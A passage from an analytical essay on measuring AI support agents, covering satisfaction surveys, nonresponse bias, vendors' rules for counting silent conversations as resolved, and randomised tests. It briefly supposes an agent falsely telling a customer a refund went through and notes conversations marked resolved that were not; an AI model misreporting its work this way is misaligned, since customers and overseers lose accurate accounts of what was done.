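A defender of ratings can accept all of this and still argue that satisfaction is a legitimate outcome in itself. A patient whose doctor listens is better off than one whose doctor doesn't, even if both recover equally fast. The critics mostly agree. Fenton and colleagues don't think patient satisfaction should be disregarded, and Kornell and Hausman would keep student ratings as long as they aren't the only basis for evaluating teachers. Even Uttl and colleagues, who are much harsher, see nothing controversial in professors using ratings as feedback for themselves.

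But this justifies publishing a satisfaction score, not calling it a success rate. *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, TheScienceBreaker's popular summary of the Harvard experiment, makes a comparison with medicine, where we want a treatment to cure the disease, not just make us feel cured. Most people would also like a pleasant doctor, but they would want to know whether a hospital's "success rate" referred to cures or to pleasant doctors.

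The name also affects what a company does next. Imagine one shop whose agent satisfies 90% of customers and completes 60% of tasks, and another whose agent satisfies 60% and completes 90%. The first shop needs to improve how its agent handles refunds, and the second needs to improve how its agent treats customers. If both publish satisfaction as success, the first will think it has little to fix, and the second may replace an agent that works. After discussing the 2017 meta-analysis, the medical education podcast KeyLIME suggested keeping student ratings but calling them "learner satisfaction" instead of "teacher evaluation".

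For a few tasks, satisfaction and success are the same. When someone asks an agent for a joke to cheer them up, the agent succeeds if they feel more cheerful, and nobody is better placed to report that. A company whose agent tells jokes and issues refunds could fairly treat its user ratings as a success rate only for the jokes.

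## Who answers the survey

Even users who can judge a result perfectly don't affect a survey-based success rate unless they answer, and very few do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of Google's coding assistant, programmers rated 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The study sampled 372 programmers who had used the assistant repeatedly, each sending it more than ten requests in nine weeks.

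Customer service surveys get more answers. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) covers a year of live chats between Samsung's staff and phone owners. Customers rated 16.2% of the 166,843 chats. In India, Canada and the United Kingdom, only 1–3% of customers answered, although their scores were similar. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports 537 ratings for 8,880 contacts (6%) with a consumer-goods company, some handled by an automated assistant and others by phone. Neither study is fully independent. Rhim worked at Samsung, and Hong and Potteiger's firm sells software that estimates satisfaction from transcripts, so it has an interest in showing that few customers answer surveys.

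The Google researchers tested a way to rate answers without asking programmers to press a button. They used the programmer's next message, which often shows what they thought of the assistant's last answer. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sorted each message into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the result as a rating of the previous answer. The model tended to classify pasted error messages as negative whatever the programmer felt, so the researchers separated the programmer's own words from the error log and scored only those words.

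The method applied to 83% of turns, all but the opening message of each conversation, which has no answer before it. Most messages showed no feeling either way. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, and together these were more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Two researchers labelled 50 turns from each category by hand, and the model agreed with them on 85% of the negative turns, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones.

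Looking for feedback in programmers' messages is a good way to find conversations worth reading, which is mainly what the researchers propose it for. It wouldn't produce a trustworthy success rate, because programmers who type "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" are as self-selected as those who press a feedback button. Nobody knows what the programmers who wrote neutral messages thought of the answers.

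### What nonresponse does to a success rate

A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer are like everyone else. Their average will be imprecise, but it won't lean either way. The trouble starts when users' chance of answering depends on how the task went. Survey researchers call that chance the response propensity, and they call the resulting error nonresponse bias. It is approximately

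bias = Cov(y, q) ÷ q̄

- y is the outcome of a task, 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
- q is the user's response propensity, such as 0.05 for someone with a 5% chance of answering.
- Cov(y, q) is the covariance of the two across all tasks, including those nobody rated. It is positive if users whose tasks succeeded are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if success makes no difference.
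- q̄ is the average propensity, which is the response rate the company should expect.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks and completes 60% of them. Everyone who answers the survey answers correctly, but one group of users is twice as likely to answer as the other:

| Who answers more | Answers after success | Answers after failure | Success rate in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose task succeeded | 6% of 6,000 = 360 | 3% of 4,000 = 120 | 360 ÷ 480 = 75% |
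| Users whose task failed | 3% of 6,000 = 180 | 6% of 4,000 = 240 | 180 ÷ 420 = 43% |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' propensities, where p is the true success rate. In the top row, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.0072. Dividing it by the average propensity of 0.048 gives 0.15, so the survey overstates success by 15 points. In the bottom row, the covariance is −0.0072 and the average propensity is 0.042, so the survey understates success by 17 points.

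The company would see only the 75% or the 43%. Nothing in the answers themselves would show which group had answered more.

The odds of success among survey answers equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of successful users' response rate to unsuccessful users' response rate. If the true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and successful users are twice as likely to answer, the odds in the survey are 3 to 1, which is a 75% success rate. Response rates affect the result only through their ratio, so a company that raised them tenfold, from 6% and 3% to 60% and 30%, would still publish 75%.

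The shortcut also shows that a survey will rank agents in the right order if the ratio is the same for all of them, but that the order can reverse if the ratio differs. For example, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks will score 75% if successful users are twice as likely to answer as unsuccessful ones. It will then rank above an agent that completes 70% and whose users are all equally likely to answer. Such a difference could easily arise if one company sends its survey only after a positive reply, as some products allow, and another sends it to all users.

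In practice, what users believe happened affects both whether they respond and what they report. With the earlier values of a and b, 90% of users whose task succeeded think it succeeded, and so do 40% of users whose task failed. That means 7,000 of the 10,000 users believe the agent did the job. If 6% of them respond and 3% of the others do, the survey will show a success rate of 82%, when the true rate is 60%. Mistaken beliefs account for 10 points of the 22-point error, and nonresponse for the other 12.

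### Why the response rate is a poor guide

A survey's response rate alone is a poor guide to how much nonresponse has biased its results. In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva collected 59 studies that measured how nonrespondents differed from respondents. The studies contained 959 estimates of bias, and the nonresponse rate by itself explained about 4% of the variation among them. Estimates from the same survey could have very different biases.

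The National Research Council's chapter *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) gives examples of surveys where nonresponse biased the results and surveys where it did not. In one example, the Pew Research Center ran two versions of a survey, one with its usual methods and a 25% response rate, and a more thorough one with a 50% response rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven.

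Surveys about volunteering did much worse. People who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. Estimates of volunteering did not show the decline seen in other measures of community life.

These examples suggest asking whether whatever leads people to respond is related to what a particular question measures. The same survey can be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another, so a company that found little bias in its satisfaction scores would still have to check for bias in reported task success.

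Groves and Peytcheva's result is little reassurance about AI ratings, because the surveys they studied had nonresponse rates of 14% to 72%. Nonresponse was 84% for Samsung's chats, 94% for the consumer-goods company and 98% for conversations with Google's coding assistant. A high response rate limits how unrepresentative the answers can be. If 60% of tasks succeed and 86% of users answer, successful users can be at most about one and a half times as likely to answer as the others. At a response rate of 2%, they could be five or ten times as likely.

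Pushing harder for answers doesn't reliably make survey results more accurate either. The National Research Council cites research in which extraordinary efforts to reach reluctant people may have increased the bias in some estimates. It also describes a 2010 study by Fricker and Tourangeau of two large US household surveys, in which the people least likely to respond tended to give lower-quality data on some measures. A company that keeps a chat window open until the customer picks a star rating might get many more ratings but learn very little from them.

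### When the answer decides who responds

Groves described several ways in which nonresponse can come about. Auerbach (2025), in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, explains three of them.

Under **separate causes**, people answer for reasons unrelated to the survey's subject. For example, users might rate an agent because they happen to have a spare minute. The company gets fewer answers than it would like, but they aren't biased.

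A **common cause** is a third factor that affects both the outcome and the decision to respond. For example, experienced customers might write clearer requests, get better results and be more willing to fill in forms. If the company knows which customers are experienced, it can correct for this by giving more weight to the others' answers.

In the **survey variable cause** model, what the survey measures affects whether people answer it. For example, customers might rate the agent because they are delighted with it, or skip the survey because they are fed up. Weighting by age, region or experience won't remove this bias, because delighted customers are still more likely to respond than fed-up ones within each group.

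Satisfaction surveys seem to fit this last and worst case, because how people feel about a service obviously influences whether they rate it, and that feeling is what the survey measures. Task success affects responses less directly, because a failure that users don't notice can't annoy them. But once users believe a task has failed, that belief can affect both whether they respond and what they answer.

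Auerbach found signs of this in the US government's annual survey of its staff, which goes to about 1.7 million people. In 2022 a third of them responded, and 31% of those said they weren't satisfied with their organisation. The survey's managers adjusted the results for agency, supervisory status, sex, age group, length of service and other characteristics, which raised the figure to 34%.

Auerbach looked instead at when people answered. Slightly under 35% of those who responded on the day the survey opened were not satisfied, compared with slightly under 27% on the day it closed six weeks later. The share would fall like this if unhappy employees responded sooner, because fewer of them would be left to answer later. Auerbach's model implies that only about 20% of all staff were unhappy and that they were twice as likely as the rest to respond on any given day. If so, the standard adjustment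 moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

The result depends on how response behaviour changed over the six weeks. The data also fit a true figure of 34%, but only if satisfied employees responded at the same rate as the others at first and at nearly twice their rate by the end. Auerbach considers a steady ratio between the two rates simpler, and found the same pattern in 2018 and 2023 and across agencies. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has checked it by asking the nonrespondents.

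A company could look for the same trend if it emails its survey and leaves it open for weeks, but not if it shows the survey in a chat window for a few seconds.

### Why more answers don't help

A company with millions of conversations can collect a lot of ratings even if only 2% of users leave one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this doesn't solve the problem. Let R be 1 for users who answered and 0 for those who didn't. The survey average is then the average of R × y divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true average of y leaves Cov(R, y) ÷ f, where f is the share of users who answered. This is the nonresponse formula again, with actual answers in place of propensities. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives

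error = d × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

- d is what Meng calls the data defect correlation, the correlation between the outcome and whether the user answered.
- The square root measures how much of the population is missing. It is zero if everyone answers.
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which for a success rate is √(p(1 − p)).

The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, if the recorded answers are true. The number of answers enters it only as a share of the whole population. Random sampling works because it keeps d extremely close to zero, and closer still in larger populations, but nothing keeps d small when people choose whether to answer.

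In the worked example where the survey shows 75%, the correlation d is only about 0.07. Even a correlation this small reduces the accuracy of the 480 answers, measured by expected squared error, to that of a random sample of about 11 tasks. If the agent's workload grew to a million tasks and users behaved the same way, the company would have 48,000 answers, but it would still publish 75%, and the answers would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 11 tasks.

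But the usual margin of error would shrink from about 4 points to 0.4, so the company would feel far more certain of the wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a paper on the 2024 US presidential election, shows mathematically that in a close race, the number of standard errors by which a poll misses grows with the square root of its sample size if the response share and d stay fixed. The same is roughly true of the agent survey. With 480 answers, it misses the true rate by about 8 standard errors, and with 48,000 it misses by about 76.

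In Meng's example, a large survey of voters in the 2016 election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate d only because the election had revealed the true result. Survey responses alone aren't enough to calculate d, because they include no data on people who didn't answer. For an AI agent, checking the outcomes of tasks that users didn't rate would serve the same purpose as the election result.

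Vaccination records provided another rare chance to compare surveys with the truth. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, took three surveys that had asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination and compared them with the count kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
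|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse, by text message and email | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos, a panel recruited by post | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

For one period in April, the Facebook survey's estimate, based on about 250,000 answers a week, was less accurate than one from ten randomly sampled people would have been. The Ipsos panel did better because the company recruited from a list of postal addresses, gave tablets and internet access to people who had none, and got answers from about half of those it approached. Being small was not an advantage in itself, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure.

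The large surveys weren't reliable for comparisons either. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, though this rose to 0.78 by May. The survey's error also grew over the spring, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. It would still have been adequate for detecting that vaccination was going up.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects to the use of d because, when calculated from the total error, it includes other mistakes, such as those caused by question wording, along with the effects of who answered. The reply also argues that a rising d doesn't prove that sampling got worse or that a survey can't track trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that d can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. The objection limits what d can show about the cause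 of an error, but it doesn't change the size of the error, which is the survey's figure minus the CDC's.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, while one with 2,700 overstated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. Of these, 24 were significantly too high and five significantly too low. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were below the benchmark, so an analyst who corrected the autumn 2021 estimates based on the direction of the error that spring would probably have made them worse.

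### Which way the bias runs

Online customer ratings usually include many five-star reviews, a smaller group of one-star reviews and few in between, a pattern researchers call a J-shaped distribution. Park and colleagues review three explanations for it: buyers were already inclined to like what they chose, people are influenced by the ratings they see before adding their own, and people with strong feelings are more likely to leave a rating.

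Samsung's chat ratings had the same shape, with 45% of raters very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied. The first two explanations don't fit well here, because everyone using the service presumably had a Samsung product already and customers couldn't see each other's ratings. That leaves strong feelings as the explanation, but we can't tell from a J shape which strong feelings are missing from the ratings. The ratings could even be accurate, if most people love the service.

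Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfaction from the text and the pauses between messages, then applied it to the unrated chats. Among customers who left a rating, 20.3% were dissatisfied. The network classed 54.5% of customers who left no rating as dissatisfied.

Some of that gap could be an artefact, because the researchers trained the network on a balanced mix of satisfied and dissatisfied customers, which makes it more likely to label customers dissatisfied. Its published error rates imply that it wrongly flags between a fifth and a quarter of satisfied customers. But if the customers who gave no rating had been as satisfied as those who did, at those error rates it would have flagged only about a third of them.

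A bigger worry is that the network's error rates may differ for customers who left no rating. Three people familiar with the ratings read 100 unrated chats and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. Their judgments agreed modestly with the network's (a kappa of 0.30), so the direction of Park and colleagues' result is more believable than its size.

Hong and Potteiger reached the same conclusion eight years later by using a language model, GPT-4.1, to predict the customer's rating out of 5 from each transcript. The predicted ratings averaged 3.62 for contacts that customers had rated and 2.91 for those they hadn't. The model also estimated that customers who left no rating had needed more effort to get help. Its predictions correlated at 0.65 with the real ratings from the chat window.

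Comparing predictions with predictions is sensible because any constant error in the model cancels out, but an error that affects unrated contacts more would not. Hong and Potteiger found that the model often scored a contact too low when the problem was still open at the end but the customer didn't mind. One customer's delivery was missing a large bag of a product. The assistant couldn't fix this but took down the details, and the customer rated the contact 5 when the model had predicted 2. If silent customers more often leave with something unresolved, the model may overestimate how unhappy they are. Hong and Potteiger warn that they couldn't check its scores for people who never answered.

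Transcript models can also overestimate satisfaction. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, only 9% of customer ratings were between 1 and 3. The model agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether a conversation was favourable, about the same as always guessing "favourable". The model identified just 31% of the conversations that customers had rated poorly. A company that used such a model to fill in missing ratings could overlook most of its unhappy customers.

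Health surveys also tend to underrepresent people in poor health. The National Research Council reports that in part of a large US health survey, nonrespondents were 59% more likely to describe their health as poor or fair than people who took part in the main survey. A Belgian survey with a 61% response rate put the share of people in poor health 19% lower than the national census did. These surveys measured health rather than satisfaction with care. But in Fenton and colleagues' national sample, satisfied patients reported better health, so a patient survey that misses sick people may well overstate satisfaction.

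Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Unhappy federal employees were apparently twice as likely to respond as happy ones. The Google programmers who expressed a feeling in their messages were far more often annoyed than pleased. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes two product surveys in which people who wrote a comment were somewhat less satisfied than respondents in general, perhaps because they hoped the company would fix the problem they described.

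That explanation might account for much of the disagreement. An employee who expects to stay in the job, or a programmer who needs working code soon, can gain something by complaining. A customer who has given up on a chat gains nothing by rating it, while a satisfied one may leave a rating out of politeness. If this is right, surveys at the end of a chat will tend to overstate satisfaction and written comments to understate it. This is a guess based on a handful of very different studies, and no experiment here tests it.

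For AI agents, the direction of this bias is mostly unknown. It may not stay the same for one product, because the mix of people who leave ratings can change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in that feedback over the period, and the researchers could not rule out that different people had started giving feedback.

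Even if we knew how satisfaction affects who responds, we wouldn't know how biased the reported success rate is. If annoyed users rarely respond, the ratings will leave out most failures that annoy people but include failures that users don't notice and report as successes. The bias depends on how common each kind of failure is, which could differ between an agent that issues refunds and one that writes code.

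One way to check whether users who didn't answer differ from those who did is to survey a random sample of the nonrespondents again. The National Research Council lists this among the standard methods but warns that it is expensive, because the second survey also needs a high response rate. A company that keeps a record of what its agent did has an easier option than most pollsters, because it can inspect a random sample of unrated tasks without needing users to reply.

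## How silence is counted

Surveys leave out everyone who doesn't answer. A resolution rate gives every conversation a result, so the company has to decide what it means when a customer reads the agent's answer and says nothing more. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations:

- In 150, a member of staff takes over.
- In 100, the customer confirms that the answer helped.
- In 50, the customer says it didn't.
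- In 700, the customer leaves without a word after the agent's answer.

If silence counts as success, the rate is 80%. If only confirmations count, it is 10%. The true rate depends on h, the share of silent customers whom the agent helped:

success rate = (100 + 700h) ÷ 1,000

This calculation assumes that customers' reports are accurate and counts the 150 handovers as tasks the agent didn't complete. If h is 60%, the success rate is 52%. If a company's guess about h is off by 10 points, its estimate of the success rate will be off by 7, and it can't estimate h from the four counts above.

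### The published rules

Intercom counts even a frustrated customer's silence as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff. Intercom records no resolution if Fin only returns a greeting or asks a clarifying question that the customer never answers. It also removes the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

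Intercom counts resolutions more generously when staff get involved. If an employee joins after Fin's answer and the customer hasn't asked for more help, Intercom still credits Fin with a resolution. It can do so even when the customer has asked for a person, if the business has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer goes quiet without providing any. That is hard to defend, because the customer didn't get the person they asked for.

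According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*, the standard report has separate charts for confirmed and assumed resolutions, so a business that uses Fin can see how much of its own rate comes from silence.

Zendesk waits 72 hours. If the customer hasn't followed up by then, a language model reads the text of the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls the conversation a verified resolution if it passes this check and a contained resolution if it fails. Until May 2026, only verified resolutions counted towards the rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the new formula alongside the old one:

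old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (verified + contained) ÷ all conversations

Zendesk's headline rate therefore now includes conversations that failed its own check. The company says the old definitions no longer captured the value of newer agents. It still shows the two kinds of resolution separately and charges only for the verified ones. It applies the new definitions to up to two years of past conversations, so a business won't see a sudden jump in its chart. But the whole line may be higher than the one the chart showed in April.

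The check is meant to separate customers who got help from those who gave up, but the model's only input is what the agent and the customer wrote. If an agent told Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, that her refund had gone through when it hadn't, the conversation could easily pass the check. The 72 hours may also end before Davis's card statement arrives.

The table applies these rules to the 1,000 conversations. It assumes that Zendesk's model passes the 100 confirmed conversations and 500 of the 700 silent ones, and that the 50 customers who said no left after doing so.

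| Rule | Conversations counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations only | 100 | 10% |
| Zendesk's old rate | 600 | 60% |
| Fin's resolution rate | 800 | 80% |
| Zendesk's new rate | 800 | 80% |
| Fin's deflection rate | 850 | 85% |

Fin's dashboard also shows a deflection rate. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines this rate to include customers who left after reacting negatively to the last answer, so it mainly measures how much work the agent kept away from staff. It is less clear how Zendesk would count the 50 unhappy customers. Its description of contained resolutions excludes anyone who gave feedback on the answer, but elsewhere Zendesk defines an automated resolution as little more than a recognised request and a response. Under that definition, its new rate would also be 85%.

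Other companies disclose less. For *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović read the public pages of twelve vendors in September 2026. Decagon quoted rates of 70% and 80% in customer case studies without defining a resolution, and Sierra published no rate. Jovanović writes for Outlearn, a competitor that gains if its rivals' numbers look inflated, but the post also breaks down Outlearn's own 29,003 conversations. Its agent closed 45.9% of them, staff took over 5.7%, and in the other 48.4% the customer left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting that last group as successes would give Outlearn a rate of 94.3%. The 45.9% isn't the true success rate either, because an agent can close a conversation without solving the problem.

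### What eBay's silent buyers thought

Researchers studying eBay faced the same problem two decades ago and found ways to estimate the experiences of customers who left no feedback. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) examined 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. After each auction, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. 32% of buyers left no rating, and 99% of the ratings from the rest were positive.

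Their method depends on having two people in each transaction. They assumed that each person had a good, mediocre or bad experience and then either posted the matching rating or said nothing. When both posted, the ratings showed both experiences. When only one did, the other person's silence was still somewhat informative, because people were silent more often after some ratings than others. For example, buyers were silent in 26% of the auctions where the seller posted a positive rating and in about 70% of those where the seller posted a negative one.

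Buyers and sellers also tended to be silent about the same auctions. Sellers said nothing in 22.5% of auctions. If their silence had been unrelated to the buyers', both would have been silent in about 3,700 auctions, but this happened in 6,026. One explanation is that some transactions disappointed both people, and that disappointed people tend to say nothing. Dellarocas and Wood looked for the mix of experiences and reporting habits that made all the observed patterns most likely. By this estimate, 81.5% of buyers were satisfied.

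Another explanation for the paired silences is that people rate those who have rated them. To allow for this, a fuller model used the timing of each rating and let one person's rating change the other's chance of posting. Favours did matter: a positive rating from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers posted their own. But the estimates changed little:

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of posting if the seller hasn't |
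|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The last figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 97%. The 3% figure is much more precise and matters more here, because it means buyers with a minor grievance almost never reported it.

If eBay had counted silence as satisfaction, the way an assumed resolution does, it would have reported that 99.3% of these buyers were satisfied. The fuller model implies that only about 37% of the silent buyers were satisfied. If h were 37% in the example above, the agent's true success rate would be 36%.

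There are good reasons not to apply that figure to AI agents. Two-thirds of the coin buyers left a rating, so silence was the exception and more likely to indicate how the trade went. Most people leave a support chat without rating it, whether or not they got help. eBay buyers also had to worry that the seller would retaliate, which chatbot users don't. And the estimate depends on the assumption that mildly dissatisfied buyers never posted positive ratings. Dellarocas and Wood argue that people who trade only once have no reason to lie, but their own results show that receiving a positive rating made sellers more likely to give one, which gave mildly dissatisfied buyers a reason to post one.

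Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, counted silence more simply. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, rated or not, so that silence counted against the seller. For the coin auctions, this would give 67% instead of 99%. Many silent buyers were happy, so the measure understates satisfaction, but it can still rank sellers correctly if silence is more common after bad purchases. To check that it reflected quality, Nosko and Tadelis tracked buyers' later behavior and found that those who had bought from sellers with low scores were less likely to buy on eBay again. Many of the transactions behind those low scores had drawn no complaint.

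### Repeat contact

A company can check the cases it assumed were resolved by counting how many customers contact it again soon afterwards. This catches some failures that weren't apparent in the first conversation, but it also counts some customers who come back about something else and misses some who give up with their problem unsolved.

In the example, the agent helped 420 of the 700 silent customers and failed the other 280. If, within a week, 15% of those it helped returned with a new question and 40% of those it failed returned with the old one, there would be 63 + 112 = 175 returns. A company that counted every return as a failure and everyone else as a success would conclude that the agent had helped 75% of the silent customers, when it had helped 60%. If 90% of the failed customers returned instead of 40%, there would be 315 returns, and the company would conclude that the agent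 had helped only 55%.

Reading the second conversation to see whether it is about the same problem removes the first kind of error but not the second. It also raises the apparent success rate. In the first scenario, the company would find 112 failures out of 700 and conclude that the agent had helped 84%.

The rate of repeat contact also depends on how a company calculates it. Fin's recontact rate covers periods of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and it divides repeat conversations by all conversations, including those that staff handled. If Fin resolves 500 of 1,000 conversations and 100 of those customers start a new one within a day, the recontact rate is 10%, even though 20% of the resolved conversations led to another contact.

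Customers can also return in ways that the company doesn't connect to the first conversation, as a poster in Intercom's forum pointed out in August 2026 (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*). Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer reopens it, but not if the customer sends an email three days later.

### An experiment with a new support agent

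Repeat contact is more useful in a randomised experiment, because customers with new questions should be equally common in both groups. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, ran one on a support service for a referral programme. Their new language-model agent answers questions such as when a bonus will arrive. It can look up customer records but can't change anything. For eight days, the researchers randomly assigned customers to this agent or to an older bot that followed 20 predefined scenarios. Each group had more than 17,500 conversations.

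| Measure | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Conversations in which the customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

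The researchers call the first measure automation and note that closing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean resolving it. Automation rose by 17.5 points, but repeat contact within five days fell by only 2.9, which at first sight seems to confirm that concern.

That comparison is unfair to the agent, because staff would have handled most of those extra conversations and presumably solved many of them. If the agent had solved exactly as many as staff, repeat contact would not have changed. The small fall is therefore a good sign. Repeat contact would have risen if the agent had closed the extra conversations mainly by giving useless answers and people had come back to try again. The result can't rule out that useless answers made people give up instead.

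The new agent's advantage also shrank with time. Between 48 hours and five days after the conversation, another 8.6% of the older bot's conversations led to a repeat contact, compared with 10.9% of the new agent's. Some of the new agent's customers apparently came back later rather than not at all. Perhaps they waited for a bonus that the agent had told them to expect, but the experiment didn't examine why they returned.

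These figures also don't show what share of problems the agent solved. Stoianov and colleagues don't report what share of conversations both closed without staff and led to no repeat contact. If their rates cover all conversations in each group, that share is between 41% and 60% for the new agent and between 21% and 57% for the older bot. These ranges overlap, so the automation and repeat-contact rates alone can't prove that the new agent did better, even on this rough measure of success.

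The best evidence that the new agent was better comes from reviewers who checked 747 conversations without knowing which system had handled them. They found far fewer errors with the new agent, mainly because it took fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed. Customers rated the new agent slightly lower on average, though not significantly so, and only about one in ten left a rating.

In an earlier trial in the same service, an agent trained to imitate a stronger model closed 82.2% of its conversations without staff, and the agent that the researchers eventually chose closed 84.4%. Reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's conversations and 0.9% of the second's. Automation rates ranked the two agents correctly, but the gap of about 2 points was little indication that the first made critical errors more than three times as often.

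These agents only provided information. Their mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a bonus, may annoy a customer. The experiment didn't test agents that can issue refunds or cancel bookings, whose mistakes can do harm that no one notices during the conversation.

### Do people with unsolved problems ask again?

A vendor can defend counting silence as a resolution by arguing that most people with an unsolved problem ask again. Intercom relies on this when it stops counting a resolution if the customer returns. Zendesk similarly presents its 72-hour window as protection against charging for abandoned chats.

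Even if most customers with unsolved problems do ask again, the published 80% success rate could be up to 20 points too high. In the example with 1,000 conversations, 200 customers showed that the agent hadn't solved their problem, either by going to a member of staff or by saying no. If 80% of customers with unsolved problems speak up, another 50 stayed silent and the true success rate is 75%. If only half speak up, another 200 stayed silent and the rate is 60%.

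The support experiment gives some evidence on whether customers ask for help when an agent fails them. Reviewers found errors in far fewer of the new agent's conversations than the older bot's, yet customers asked for a person almost exactly as often. If customers reliably asked for help after a failure, those requests would probably have fallen too. Repeat contact within 48 hours did fall, by 5.2 points, so some people probably do try again. But this is an indirect test, because many of the errors may not have left the customer with an unsolved problem. The older bot also sent more conversations to staff, which may have spared some customers from having to ask.

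In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), a Fin customer, reviewed the 16 conversations that Fin had marked as resolved over four weeks and judged that 9 of them were not. That would reduce Fin's resolution rate for the 40 conversations from that period from 40% to 17.5%. The sample is tiny and the reviewer was already annoyed with the rule, so this is weak evidence about Fin's average. It does show that an agent can keep counting problems as resolved when staff can see that it didn't solve them.

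The eBay estimates suggest that the reply is more likely to hold for serious problems than for minor ones. Very dissatisfied buyers usually spoke up, while mildly dissatisfied ones almost never did. By analogy, a customer who is missing $54 will probably write again, and one who got a vague answer about delivery times will probably look elsewhere or forget about it. An agent that mostly handles small questions could therefore fail many customers and receive very few complaints.

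Customers also can't ask again about a mistake they haven't noticed, such as a refund to the wrong card.

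## Whether users can tell if the task was done

Measuring how often users miss a failure requires comparing people's opinions with an outcome check on the same conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon did this for customer-service agents in their GAUGE study. They found that conversations people rated as satisfying had failed about as often as conversations overall.

### What satisfied raters missed

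The study covers 25 agents, built on models from six companies, in about 3,700 conversations. The tasks came from the successor to τ-bench, and a language model played the customer. The outcome check for airline tasks is fully automatic and works like τ-bench's. The check for shop tasks also uses a language model's judgment, but that changed the result in only 4.5% of the runs where it applied.

Three people rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see and didn't know whether the task had succeeded. The transcripts came from twelve versions of a single agent, four of them deliberately broken, and not from the 25 agents. The raters mostly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless rating probably doesn't explain the results.

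The agent failed the task in 86 of the 150 conversations (57.3%). It also failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that the raters gave an average of 5 or more (57.5%), so a high rating made success no more likely. The failure rate among highly rated conversations is informative only when compared with the overall rate. If 90% of all the conversations had failed, the same 57.5% would have shown that the raters were quite good at spotting success.

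The same counts show that a and b from the earlier formula were almost equal. The raters were satisfied with 17 of the 64 successful conversations and 23 of the 86 failed ones, about 27% of each. If they kept judging the same way, an agent would score about 27% whether it completed every task or none.

Forty conversations is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%. A measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, makes use of all 150. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

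AUC = P(success rated higher) + ½ P(tie)

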